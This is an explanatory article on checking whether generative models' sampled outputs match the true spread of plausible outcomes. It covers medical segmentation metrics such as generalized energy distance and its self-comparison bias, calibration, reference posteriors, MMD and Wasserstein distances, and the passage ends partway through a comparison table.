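# Checking whether a model's sampled alternatives match the true spread of plausible outcomes

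## What it means for sampled alternatives to be faithful

In many prediction tasks, one input allows several correct outputs, which researchers call one-to-many prediction. A conventional model still returns a single output. A generative model returns a different sample each time it runs on the same input, so a user can collect ten or a hundred samples and treat them as a picture of the possible outcomes. That picture is useful only if the samples vary as the real outcomes do, with the same kinds of outcome appearing in the same proportions. Checking this is harder than checking whether a single prediction is right, mostly because we usually observe only one real outcome per input.

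Such tasks are common. *Deterministic Mode Proposals* (2026), a paper on ambiguous images, gives examples such as predicting how a wildfire will spread or where a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will be next. Two medical cases show the problem in more detail.

Radiologists who outline lung nodules by hand, small spots on a CT scan that may or may not be cancer, disagree about where a lesion ends and also about whether there is one. The standard public collection, LIDC-IDRI, holds 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients. Four radiologists from a pool of twelve marked each scan independently, then saw one another's marks without names and could revise their own. They still often disagreed. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928 of them, according to Fenimore, Armato and colleagues (2011) in *The Lung Image Database Consortium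 (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, cropped the scans around the lesions and noted that up to three of the four outlines for an image can be empty. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) uses similar crops, and half of their outlines are blank on average, even though at least one radiologist outlined something in every crop.

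The other case is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The scanner records Fourier coefficients, numbers that give the strength of each wave pattern in the image, and software computes the image from them. Recording fewer coefficients shortens the scan, but then many images fit the data. *Bayesian Uncertainty-Aware MRI Reconstruction* (2026) presents one method for this problem.

A two-pixel image has two Fourier coefficients, the sum of the pixel values and their difference. If a scanner records only the sum, and the sum is 10, then (5, 5), (3, 7) and (9, 1) all fit. The forward operator is the step from image to measurement, here adding the pixels. Its null space is the set of changes to the image that leave the measurement the same, here raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount. Lee and Choi (2026) explain in *Measured-Subspace Consistency* that, if noise is negligible,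 alternative reconstructions of a real scan may differ only in the null space, because the measurement determines everything else. With noise, the measured part may also vary, up to the noise level.

### The true distribution and the model's

Here x is the input and y is the outcome, though papers on image reconstruction often swap the letters. The true conditional distribution, p(y|x), gives how often each outcome would occur if the same input arose many times. For the MRI scan, p(y|x) describes how anatomy varies among all patients whose scans would have produced exactly these measurements. For the lung scan, y is an outline that a qualified reader would draw, so p(y|x) describes how outlines vary between readers, not where the tumour really ends.

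In the MRI case Bayes' rule ties the distribution to two simpler ones:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

Here p(y) is the prior, the distribution of outcomes before anyone sees the input, and p(x|y) is the probability that the scanner would produce measurement x from image y. The result, p(y|x), is the posterior. If an image has two pixels and the scanner records their sum as 10, p(x|y) rules out every pair with a different sum, and only the prior determines whether (5, 5) is more likely than (9, 1). The posterior that a model has to match therefore depends on the patient population. It also depends on what x contains, so adding a second scan of the same patient changes it.

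The model draws its samples from its own distribution, q(y|x), and K is the number of samples, or draws, per input. The model is faithful if q(y|x) equals p(y|x) for every x. Equivalently, for every x, a faithful model gives each region, meaning any set of outcomes such as "the lesion is present" or "the outline covers more than 50 square millimetres", the same probability as the true distribution does. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this second statement.

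A model's samples can be unfaithful in several ways. Their spread, meaning how much the samples for one input differ from each other, can be too small or too large. A mode, which is a distinct kind of plausible outcome such as "lesion" or "no lesion", can be missing, which researchers call mode collapse. The modes can also all be present but in the wrong proportions.

Correct probabilities for single pixels do not prevent these failures. Kohl and colleagues give the example of a patch of fur under a sofa that belongs to a cat or a dog. A model can correctly label every pixel "50% cat, 50% dog", yet drawing the pixels independently produces a speckled mix of cat and dog. Faithful samples must therefore reproduce the spread of whole outlines or whole images.

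For some tasks, samples need to match the proportions of plausible outcomes as well as include them all. *Deterministic Mode Proposals* argues that for many critical tasks the more basic job is to find the set of plausible outcomes. That seems right when the danger is a possibility nobody considered. But a doctor deciding on a biopsy also needs the proportions, because a lesion that one reader in twenty would mark calls for a different decision from one that half of them would mark.

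### A two-valued example

Suppose that for some input the outcome is −1 or +1, each half the time; −1 might stand for "no lesion" and +1 for "lesion". A model that must give one guess g, and pays the squared distance between guess and outcome, has the expected error

½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1

This is smallest at g = 0, where it equals 1. The best guess under squared error is thus a value that never occurs.

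*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) shows that a network that minimises squared error learns the average outcome for each input, and that the average of several correct values need not be correct. One of its examples is a robot arm that can reach the same spot with its elbow up or down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles puts the hand somewhere else. Similarly, *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) explains that the average of all the images consistent with a measurement is usually a blur that does not look like any of them.

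Four models cover the main ways of handling the −1/+1 input. The table gives each model's expected squared error, first for a single draw and then for the average of a very large number of draws.

| Model | Its draws | Error of one draw | Error of the averaged draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −1 or +1, half the time each | 2 | 1 |
| Collapsed on +1 | always +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 0 | always 0 | 1 | 1 |
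| Too wide | −2 or +2, half the time each | 5 | 1 |

Developers usually choose between models by held-out accuracy, measured as the error on cases they kept out of training. Scoring single draws favours the model that never produces a possible outcome and gives the faithful and collapsed models the same score. The collapsed model's score differs when draws are averaged first, but the other three models still tie. More test data would not help, because these scores are already the exact expected values.

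The faithful model's expected squared error is twice that of the best guess in general, not only in this example. A draw from the true distribution and the real outcome are independent values with the same mean and variance, so the expected squared distance between them is twice that variance. The expected squared distance between the average outcome and the real one is just the variance. Blau and Michaeli state for image restoration in general that drawing from the true posterior gives exactly twice the smallest possible squared error. Choosing models by squared error therefore works against faithful ones wherever the input is ambiguous. Where an input has only one possible outcome, the variance is zero and the conflict disappears.

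Changing the error measure does not fix this problem. If +1 occurs 60% of the time instead of half and we count exact matches, a model that always returns +1 is right 60% of the time. The faithful model is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so the collapsed model again scores better. Blau and Michaeli proved more generally that minimising a measure of distance between output and original, whichever measure is chosen, does not guarantee that the outputs will follow the distribution of real images in every setting.

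The damage also shows when someone pools predictions over many cases. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) uses the law of total variance, under which the variance of the outcomes equals the average variance within each input plus the variance of the best guesses. For inputs like the one above, this gives 1 = 1 + 0. The outcomes are split between −1 and +1, but the best guesses are all 0, so a histogram of the guesses would suggest that the outcomes don't vary.

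### Sharpness and two kinds of calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguished sharpness from calibration, which are easy to confuse. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distribution is, whatever the truth. Calibration is the agreement between predictions and what then happens, so judging it requires outcomes. The models that always return +1 or always return 0 are as sharp as a model can be, but that alone doesn't make them good models.

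Coverage makes calibration measurable. If a model gives a region 90% probability, then 90% is the region's nominal level, and its coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside it. A model is overconfident if its spread is so narrow that its regions contain too few outcomes, and underconfident if its spread is too wide. In the two-valued example, the collapsed model puts all its probability on +1, but the outcome is +1 only half the time. The too-wide model puts no probability between −1.5 and +1.5, where the outcome always lies.

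There are two quite different claims that a model "has 90% coverage". Calibrated for each input means that the 90% holds at every single input, over all the outcomes that input could have. Calibrated on average means that it holds over the whole stream of inputs, some of which may have far more coverage and some far less. In symbols, let R(x) be a region with q(R(x)|x) = α, where α is the nominal level:

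- for each input: p(R(x)|x) = α at every x
- on average: the mean of p(R(x)|x) over all inputs x equals α

Correct coverage at every input implies correct coverage on average, but the reverse is not true, as a simulated weather forecast from Gneiting and colleagues shows. Each day the state of the atmosphere is a number μ, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and predicts that day's distribution exactly. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and predicts the long-run distribution every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Its 90% interval runs from −2.33 to +2.33 and contains 90% of the outcomes over many days. But the interval contains 98% of the possible outcomes on a day with μ = 0 and only 63% on a day with μ = 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% interval is also shorter, 3.29 units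 against 4.65, which is why Gneiting and colleagues advise preferring the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated.

The climatological forecaster is a model that returns the prior. Its counterpart for lung scans would ignore the scan and pick outlines at random from the archive. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) point out that the prior always passes a test of average coverage, whereas correct coverage at every input, for every region, amounts to q(y|x) = p(y|x). Users want this stronger property, but the data rarely allow anyone to check it. A finite set of calibration data also cannot guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution. That limit dates from 2012, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) tries to soften it.

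### What the checker has to compare with

How close a check can come to the question depends mostly on how much of the truth is available.

| What the checker has | Example | Check it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Several true answers per input | four radiologists' outlines of one lesion | compare the draws with the answers, input by input |
| The full answer | a simulated physics problem | measure the distance between the model's distribution and the true one |
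| One outcome per input | an undersampled scan and the full scan of the same patient | score the draws and measure their coverage, averaged over many inputs |
| Inputs and outcomes without pairing | noisy images from one source, clean images from another | compare all the draws together with all the outcomes together |
| Partial or noisy truth | an undersampled scan and nothing else | test whether the draws agree with what the scanner recorded |

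Reference data with several answers per input come closest to the definition of faithfulness, but there are usually only a few answers for each input. With four readers, the observed proportions can only be multiples of 25%, so they cannot show whether a rare reading has a probability of 5% or 15%.

The true spread of plausible outcomes can be sampled when the forward operator and the prior are both known and enough computing power is available. *PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two methods. Rejection sampling generates a large pool of candidates from the prior and keeps those whose simulated measurement matches the real one. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk that in the long run visits each outcome in proportion to its probability. The resulting trusted samples are called a reference posterior. If a model's samples match it well, that is strong evidence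 that the model is faithful on these problems, but weaker evidence that it is faithful on a hospital's scans, where the prior is unknown.

Checkers usually have paired data, in which each input comes with an outcome observed for that case. As Sharief and colleagues point out, the checker can draw any number of samples from the model but has only one from the true distribution for each input. If the two-valued input comes up once and the outcome is +1, the faithful model and the collapsed one both look fine. The checker can detect the difference only across many inputs, using coverage or a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the true distribution.

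Bao, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Based Unpaired Data Learning for Inverse Problems* that pairs of inputs and outcomes can be prohibitively expensive or impossible to collect in medical and astronomical imaging, and that separate collections of each do not determine which outcomes go with which inputs. Suppose inputs A and B are equally common, and so are outcomes −1 and +1. A might always give +1 and B always −1, or the reverse, or each might give both outcomes half the time. The two collections look identical in all three cases but p(y|x) differs, so a checker with only unpaired data cannot tell which spread is the true one.

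When only part of the truth is known, samples can be tested against the part of the measurement that was recorded. Lee and Choi's version needs no reference image. It checks whether repeated draws disagree about coefficients the scanner has already measured. In the two-pixel case, with negligible noise, a draw of (4, 7) fails because it sums to 11 rather than 10, while (3, 7) and (5, 5) pass. A model that returned (5, 5) every time would also pass.

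## Comparing draws with several expert answers: medical segmentation

In 2018, Kohl and colleagues published what is now the usual procedure for comparing a model's draws with several expert outlines, together with the Probabilistic U-Net, a model that produces many possible outlines from one scan. For each test image, the checker collects the M expert masks, which label every pixel as lesion or not lesion, and samples K masks from the model. The checker then computes one distance between the two sets and averages it over all test images.

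### The generalized energy distance

Most papers compare two masks by their intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The distance between the masks is d = 1 − IoU. Two 40-pixel masks that share 30 pixels cover 50 pixels in total, so their IoU is 0.6 and their distance is 0.4. Two empty masks would give 0/0, so Kohl and colleagues set their distance to 0, which gives a model credit for agreeing with a reader that there is no lesion. An empty mask has distance 1 from any non-empty mask, however many pixels that mask covers.

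The generalized energy distance (GED) combines three average distances. If s and s′ are two independent draws from the model, and y and y′ are the masks of two experts chosen independently, then

GED = 2·E[d(s, y)] − E[d(s, s′)] − E[d(y, y′)]

where E stands for the average. The three terms measure how far the draws lie from the experts, how much the draws differ from each other, and how much the experts do. The subtractions are necessary because even a perfect model's draws differ from any one expert's mask when the experts disagree.

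Suppose half of all experts would outline region A in an image and the other half would outline region B, which is the same size and does not overlap A. A model that outlines each region half the time scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model that always outlines A scores 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that always outlines A and B as one region also scores 0.5, because that region has an IoU of 0.5 with each of them.

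No model can score below the faithful one. Substituting d = 1 − IoU turns the formula into

E[IoU(s, s′)] + E[IoU(y, y′)] − 2·E[IoU(s, y)]

This has the form of a squared distance between two vectors, a·a + b·b − 2a·b, and it is one because IoU is a positive definite kernel, which means it behaves like an inner product. GED is therefore never negative, and it is 0 only when q(y|x) = p(y|x). Kohl and colleagues give a different reason, that 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. Their conclusion holds for IoU, but the triangle inequality alone is not enough, since the formula can go negative for some other distances that obey it.

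### The bias from comparing a mask with itself

In practice the checker has only K draws and M expert masks. Kohl and colleagues replace each average by a sum over all pairs:

GED = (2/KM) Σ d(sᵢ, yⱼ) − (1/K²) Σ d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (1/M²) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

This plug-in estimate makes the model's spread too small, because K of the K² pairs of draws compare a mask with itself and contribute a distance of 0. The experts' spread is underestimated for the same reason. In the example with regions A and B, two independent masks differ half the time. With four experts the estimated disagreement is on average 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375, and with 16 draws the estimated spread is on average 0.5 × 15/16 = 0.469. A perfect model then scores on average 1 − 0.375 − 0.469 = 0.156 instead of 0.

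More generally, the plug-in estimate is too high by the draws' true spread divided by K plus the experts' true disagreement divided by M. For the perfect model in this example that gives:

| Draws K | Expected plug-in GED with four experts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.130 |
| unlimited | 0.125 |

The unbiased version leaves out the self-comparisons and divides by K(K − 1) and M(M − 1) instead of K² and M². It needs at least two draws and two experts, and it can be negative for a single image. If the experts split two against two and the 16 draws split eight against eight, it gives 1 − 0.533 − 0.667 = −0.2. The checker should keep negative values, because dropping them would bias the average over images.

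The experts' part of the bias is the same for every model and cannot change a ranking. The draws' part can, because it gives spread less weight than it should have. Suppose a share p of experts would outline B, with p below one half, and the rest A. The expected plug-in score is then lowest for a model that draws B with probability

½ − (1 − 2p) / (2(1 − 1/K))

If B's true share is 20%, the best-scoring model draws it 10% of the time when K = 4, and 18% when K = 16. If the true share is 1/(2K) or less, the best-scoring model never draws B. Small K therefore favours overconfident models.

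Kohl and colleagues report that the Probabilistic U-Net's GED on the LIDC-IDRI lung scans falls from 0.811 with one draw to 0.388 with four, 0.321 with eight and 0.287 with 16. The model's distribution does not depend on the number of draws, so the expected unbiased score would stay the same, although they interpret the decline as a sign of a better match to the experts. The four scores lie within 0.01 of the curve 0.253 + 0.55/K, which is what comparing each draw with itself produces for a model with a spread of 0.55.

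De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (*Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, 2025) define GED by its averages and do not give an estimator, but their results fit the plug-in version. Their model, Flow-SSN, has a spread of 0.518 on the lung scans, so going from 16 to 100 draws should lower the plug-in score by 0.518 × (1/16 − 1/100) = 0.027. The reported score falls by 0.028, from 0.210 to 0.182. They also tested a version on retinal photographs on which seven eye specialists had outlined the optic cup. The score there was 0.116 with 16 draws, 0.089 with 100 and 0.081 with 512, and they describe the last drop as a further significant gain. Self-comparison accounts for about 0.024 of the first drop and about half of the second, and the second drop comes from a single run.

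### Whether GED rewards diversity

*Tyche* (Rakic, Wong and colleagues, 2024) repeats the common criticism that GED rewards excessive diversity. The criticism has some merit. Suppose all experts agree on one mask and no draw overlaps it. GED is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 if the draws are all identical, and 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 if they don't overlap each other either. Scattering the wrong answers therefore halves the score, although none of them is any better.

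This can also happen in less extreme cases. A model that always returns the same mask, with an IoU of 0.4 with the agreed mask, scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A model whose draws have an IoU of 0.3 with the agreed mask and 0.2 with each other scores 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. The second model's GED is half as large, even though every one of its draws is worse.

The true distribution still scores 0 in each case, so excessive diversity never beats the right answer. The criticism applies to rankings among models that are all wrong, which in practice means most rankings. A checker can deal with it by reporting the three terms separately. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, do so for MRI scans of cancer of the upper throat, which four radiologists outlined:

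| Model | Draws to experts | Spread of draws | GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-Global | 0.335 | 0.000 | 0.376 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.332 | 0.008 | 0.361 |
| ProSeg, sampling across expert styles | 0.350 | 0.187 | 0.218 |
| D-Persona, first stage | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.213 |

D-Persona has the lowest GED even though its draws lie farthest from the experts on average. This is reasonable because average distance alone favors a single central mask, just as squared error favors a single average guess. The average distance between the experts' own masks is 0.295, or 0.393 without self-comparison. All four models vary less than that, so more spread is a step in the right direction. The table cannot show whether D-Persona's extra spread resembles the radiologists' disagreement or merely offsets its greater distance from their masks.

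A low GED means that the model's distribution is close to the experts', however wide or narrow the two are. If the experts agree, adding spread to a correct model raises its GED from 0. Some papers nevertheless treat GED as a measure of diversity alone. Liu and colleagues write that a lower GED means greater dispersion, and they cite ProSeg's lower score on lung scans than on throat scans as evidence that its lung outlines are more diverse. *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists GED as its diversity measure.

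Baru, Dadi and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation Using Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge*, propose a Diversity Divergence Index as a complement. One version compares each draw with all the experts and adds up how much the resulting patterns differ between draws. They treat higher values as better, but the formula has no target for how much the draws should differ, so it is more open to the criticism than GED is.

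### Scores that match draws with experts

Hungarian-matched IoU pairs the model's sampled masks one to one with the experts' masks. Li and colleagues first repeat the masks in each set until both sets are the same size, so with 16 draws and four experts, each expert's mask appears four times. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning one set of items to another, then finds the pairing with the highest total IoU, and the score is the average IoU over the pairs. The score depends on how often each kind of mask appears, because surplus masks of one kind have to be paired with masks of another kind.

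With only four experts, however, this score penalises models for drawing rare outcomes. Suppose 10% of experts would outline B and the rest A, again without overlap. All four experts then outline A in 66% of such images, and any draw of B is matched to a mask it does not overlap. Even with unlimited draws, a model that never draws B gets the highest expected score, and the same is true for any outcome with a true probability below about 16%. The unbiased GED avoids this problem because it averages over pairs of masks, so two experts per image are enough to make its expected value correct. Even a perfect model has an average matched IoU below 1. When A and B are equally likely, its average is 0.775 with four experts and 16 draws.

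Papers may also calculate matched IoU differently. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report a matched IoU of about 0.87 for Flow-SSN on the lung scans, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for earlier models with similar GED. They don't mention repeating masks. If they run the algorithm directly on four experts and 100 draws, it picks the four best-matching draws and drops the other 96. That would explain the high values and why the score on retinal photographs rises from 0.766 with 16 draws to 0.881 with 512.

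The Dice score of two masks is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas, which gives 60/80 = 0.75 for the two 40-pixel outlines above. Maximum Dice takes the highest Dice score that any draw achieves for each expert, then averages over experts. It deliberately ignores the other draws, so it doesn't measure whether the draws appear in the right proportions. Rakic and colleagues justify this for a doctor who picks one outline from a short list and needs only one good candidate. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a diffusion model called CIMD has the worst GED on lung scans (0.321 with 100 draws) but a maximum Dice of 0.915, while the Probabilistic U-Net has a GED of 0.252 and a maximum Dice of 0.681.

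Soft Dice doesn't measure which pixels appear together in a mask. Liu and colleagues average the expert masks into a map that gives, for each pixel, the share of experts who marked it, and do the same with the draws. They cut both maps at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, compute Dice at each cut and average the results. A model that turns on each pixel of A and B at random half the time produces the same average map as a faithful one and can get the same score. With four experts, the cuts also count one level of agreement twice. The map takes only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the cuts at 0.5 and 0.7 both select the pixels that at least three experts marked.

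### What models score on the lung scans

Researchers typically cut the LIDC-IDRI scans into 15,096 small images with four masks each. The table gives GED, where lower is better.

| Model | Reported by | K = 16 | K up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net (2018) | Kohl and colleagues | 0.287 | – |
| Probabilistic U-Net, as listed later | Li and colleagues | 0.310 | 0.252 |
| CCDM, a diffusion model (2023) | Li and colleagues | 0.212 | 0.183 |
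| Flow-SSN (2025) | De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| ATFM (2025) | Li and colleagues | 0.206 | 0.162 |

Kohl and colleagues state that they use the plug-in estimate. The other two papers report only the averages. If Flow-SSN's numbers are plug-in values, as the fit above suggests, even a perfect model would score above 0. It would score roughly 0.16 with 16 draws and 0.135 with 100, assuming that the radiologists' masks differ from each other about as much as Flow-SSN's draws do. Flow-SSN would then be about 0.05 above the best possible score, and most of its reported score would come from the estimator's bias. Reporting the unbiased estimate would show much more clearly how much the newest models can still improve.

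The lead of ATFM, the model by Li and colleagues, is less certain than it looks. They report an 11.5% improvement over the next-best model with 100 draws, but the lead is only 1% with 16 draws. ATFM's own score falls by 0.026, from 0.188 with 32 draws to 0.162 with 100. Comparing draws with themselves affects the score less as the number of draws grows. Because no distance exceeds 1, this can lower the expected score by at most 1/32 − 1/100 = 0.021 between those settings, and by about 0.011 for a model with a spread near 0.5. The standard deviation between runs is only 0.001 to 0.002, so something besides the number of draws probably differs between the two scores.

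Differences between evaluations can be as large as the differences between models. CCDM scores 0.212 in the table above but scored 0.264 when Baru and colleagues reran it. Using six draws instead of 16 would produce a gap of that size. Rakic and colleagues use 1 − Dice as the distance and eight draws, so their lung-scan scores, such as 0.40 for their own model, are not comparable with those in the table. ProSeg scores 0.108 with 50 draws, but on a smaller, 1,609-image version of the data, where even the Probabilistic U-Net scores 0.217.

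*SeqSAM* (Towle, Chen and Zhou, 2025) adapts a general segmentation model to produce a sequence of masks, and reports 0.213 with ten draws. Its model is also given a box around one of the experts' non-empty masks, chosen at random. The box shows that a lesion is present and roughly how large it is, which the other models have to predict. The paper also tests on the kidney scans from QUBIQ, a challenge dataset with several experts per image. Only four of the 24 kidney scans, which have three outlines each, are for testing, so differences between models there are weak evidence of which is better.

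On the lung scans, much of the score depends on whether a draw contains a lesion, because an empty mask is at distance 1 from any non-empty one. Kohl and colleagues test this separately by drawing 16 masks, counting how many contain a lesion, and using the count to predict whether the radiologists disagreed about its presence. The Probabilistic U-Net gets 73.6% of cases right, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble of separately trained ordinary U-Nets. They also note that it is sometimes too uncertain about a lesion that all four radiologists marked.

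### Are four experts a fair sample of opinion?

All these scores treat the expert masks as independent samples from p(y|x). That is only partly true for LIDC-IDRI, because Kohl and colleagues use the revised masks from the second reading. Readers who adjust their marks toward their colleagues' will disagree less than readers who work alone. A model that matches these masks reproduces the spread of opinion after consultation, so it may seem overconfident at a hospital where one radiologist reads each scan.

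Cropping around the lesions distorts the proportions in the other direction, because a spot enters the data only if at least one of the four radiologists outlined it. If 10% of radiologists would mark a faint spot, the chance that at least one of four marks it is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. When such a spot does enter the data, on average 0.10/0.34 = 29% of the four radiologists marked it. A model that learns from these crops and scores perfectly on them will therefore overstate the probability of a lesion on similar spots in ordinary scans, and no score computed on the crops can reveal this.

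Experts also differ in habit. One radiologist may draw generous outlines on every scan and another tight ones, even where the edge is clear. Because y is a reader's outline, p(y|x) includes both these habits and real ambiguity in the image. A surgeon who wants to know where the tumour might end cares only about the ambiguity. Separating the two requires outlines from the same experts across many images, which the throat-cancer data have but the lung data lack, because the four readers change from scan to scan.

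Liu and colleagues work around this by sorting the four lung masks of each image by area and assigning them to four "virtual" experts, each of whom always gets the mask of the same rank. This creates consistent habits that no real reader had. They train a separate U-Net on each expert's masks. On the lung data, each network agrees best with the virtual expert it was trained on. On the throat data, the networks trained on the second and fourth radiologists agree better with the first radiologist than with the ones they were trained on. Results on virtual experts are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can learn a real radiologist's style.

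### Calibration and volume in the CURVAS challenge

The 2024 CURVAS challenge used abdominal CT scans in which three experts had outlined the pancreas, kidneys and liver. Entrants submitted a probability for each voxel, a small volume element of the scan, instead of a set of masks. A 2025 follow-up turned to pancreatic tumours.

The expected calibration error, one of the scores, groups voxels by the model's stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of voxels that the expert marked. The organisers compute it against each expert separately and then take the mean. This works well if the experts disagree at random, but if they differ by habit it penalises a model that matches them as a group. Suppose one expert always includes a rim of tissue that the other two always leave out. A model that gives the rim a probability of 1/3 matches the group. Its error is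 1/3 against each of the two experts who leave the rim out and 2/3 against the one who includes it, so the mean is 4/9. A model that gives the rim a probability of 0 has errors of 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/3, so it scores better. Pooling the experts' votes before computing the error would give the first model an error of 0 and the second an error of 1/3.

Another score compares volumes, which matter to doctors who follow the size of an organ or lesion over time. The organisers add up the voxel probabilities to get one predicted volume, fit a normal curve to the three experts' volumes, and compare the two with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for single numbers. The experts supply the distribution and the model supplies the single value, which reverses the usual roles. If the experts measure 8, 10 and 12 millilitres, a prediction of 10 scores best, whether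 the model is certain of it or spreads its probability widely. Testing the model's spread would require calculating the volume of each draw separately and comparing the distribution of those volumes with the experts' volumes.

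## Testing on problems whose full set of answers is known

Four expert answers per input give little information about rare outcomes. In a simulated problem, the checker chooses the prior and the forward operator, and so can draw thousands of outcomes from p(y|x) for a single input. The checker then compares the model's draws with this reference posterior.

### Building a reference posterior

The checker draws an outcome y from the prior, applies the forward operator and adds noise to get x, the model's only input. The checker must then sample p(y|x), and the best method depends on the prior and the forward operator.

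In the easiest case a formula gives the answer. Suppose y is a single number and the prior has three modes: 40% of outcomes lie around −5, 30% around 0 and 30% around 5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. If x = 2, the posterior weight of each mode is proportional to

(prior weight) × exp(−(2 − m)²/52)

where m is the centre of the mode and 52 is twice the total variance, 2 × (25 + 1). The weights come to 23%, 40% and 37%. To sample the posterior, the checker picks a mode with these probabilities and then draws from a normal distribution around it. Scope Crafts and Villa (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Provide Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Inverse Problems?*, use a ten-dimensional prior with the same three weights and centres.

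Rejection sampling works for any forward operator that the checker can simulate. In the two-pixel image with a recorded sum of 10, suppose each pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10. The checker keeps the roughly 2% of random images whose sum is within 0.1 of the recorded one. The number of candidates needed rises quickly with the number of measurements. If a second, independent reading also matched 2% of the time, only one candidate in 2,500 would survive. For a carbon storage problem, Yao and colleagues start from 2 million candidate rock formations and keep about 26,000 per test case. A neural network replaces the flow simulator to make this feasible, so the reference also contains the network's errors.

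Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, use Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain method that redraws one group of unknowns at a time from its exact distribution given all the others. Their signals are Lévy processes, here running totals of 64 independent random steps. Some of their step distributions produce occasional huge jumps, which makes the posterior hard to sample directly. But such a step can be treated as a normally distributed step with a random variance. The sampler alternates between drawing the signal, which is normally distributed once the variances are known, and drawing the variances, which are independent of each other once the signal is known. It discards the first 100,000 rounds and keeps the next 200,000.

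### Checking the reference itself

A faulty reference can make a good model look bad. The usual check on Markov chain methods is to run several chains and compare the variation between them with the variation within each. The ratio is close to 1 when the chains agree. In a problem modelled on X-ray tomography, Scope Crafts and Villa ran ten chains of 200,000 rounds and got a ratio of at most 1.0006, with the equivalent of at least 47,000 independent draws. But chains that are all stuck in the same mode also agree. For their hardest problem, Scope Crafts and Villa therefore sampled the part of the posterior belonging to each prior mode separately, then combined the parts according to their weights.

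Yao and colleagues built two independent references for each problem and scored the same models against both. The scores differed by at most 8%, or 13% for a measure based on the power spectrum, so the references are large enough to separate models whose scores differ clearly. The comparison cannot reveal an error that both references share.

The carbon storage reference may contain such an error. The measurement is 128 readings of carbon dioxide saturation, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.04. The probability of these readings should depend on the sum of the 128 squared mismatches, but the published acceptance formula uses their average. This has the same effect as assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.04 × √128 = 0.45 on every reading, although saturation ranges only from 0 to 1. A candidate that is off by 0.08 everywhere then gets a relative weight of e⁻² = 0.14 instead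 of e⁻²⁵⁶. If the code follows the formula, the reference is much wider than the true posterior, and a perfect model would look overconfident. The appendix also uses the average for the other problems, but the main text uses the sum.

### Comparing two sets of samples

The simplest comparison takes the average and the standard deviation of each pixel over the model's draws and over the reference samples. The error of the mean is

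‖mean of draws − mean of reference‖ / ‖mean of reference‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. The error of the standard deviation has the same form.

These errors do not depend on how pixels vary together. Suppose the recorded sum of a two-pixel image is 10 and the true outcomes, (3, 7) and (7, 3), are equally likely. A model that returns (3, 3) and (7, 7) equally often has the right mean, 5, and the right standard deviation, 2, at both pixels, but neither image fits the measurement because they sum to 6 and 14.

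The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole images. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two images, usually

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/h)

where h sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar. For independent draws s and s′ from the model and y and y′ from the reference,

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(s, y)]

The generalized energy distance used for lung outlines has this form, with IoU as the kernel. With the exponential kernel, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are equal.

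The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the draws with the reference samples along many random directions. Each direction is a list of pixel weights, which the checker uses to compute a weighted sum of the pixels for every draw and every reference sample. If the two sets have the same size, the checker sorts both lists of sums and averages the gaps between values of equal rank to get the Wasserstein distance for that direction. The final score is the average over all the directions.

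In the two-valued example, where the true outcome is −1 or +1 with equal probability, only one direction exists. The table compares the four earlier models with a fifth that draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Wasserstein distance | MMD², h = 4 | MMD², h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed on +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
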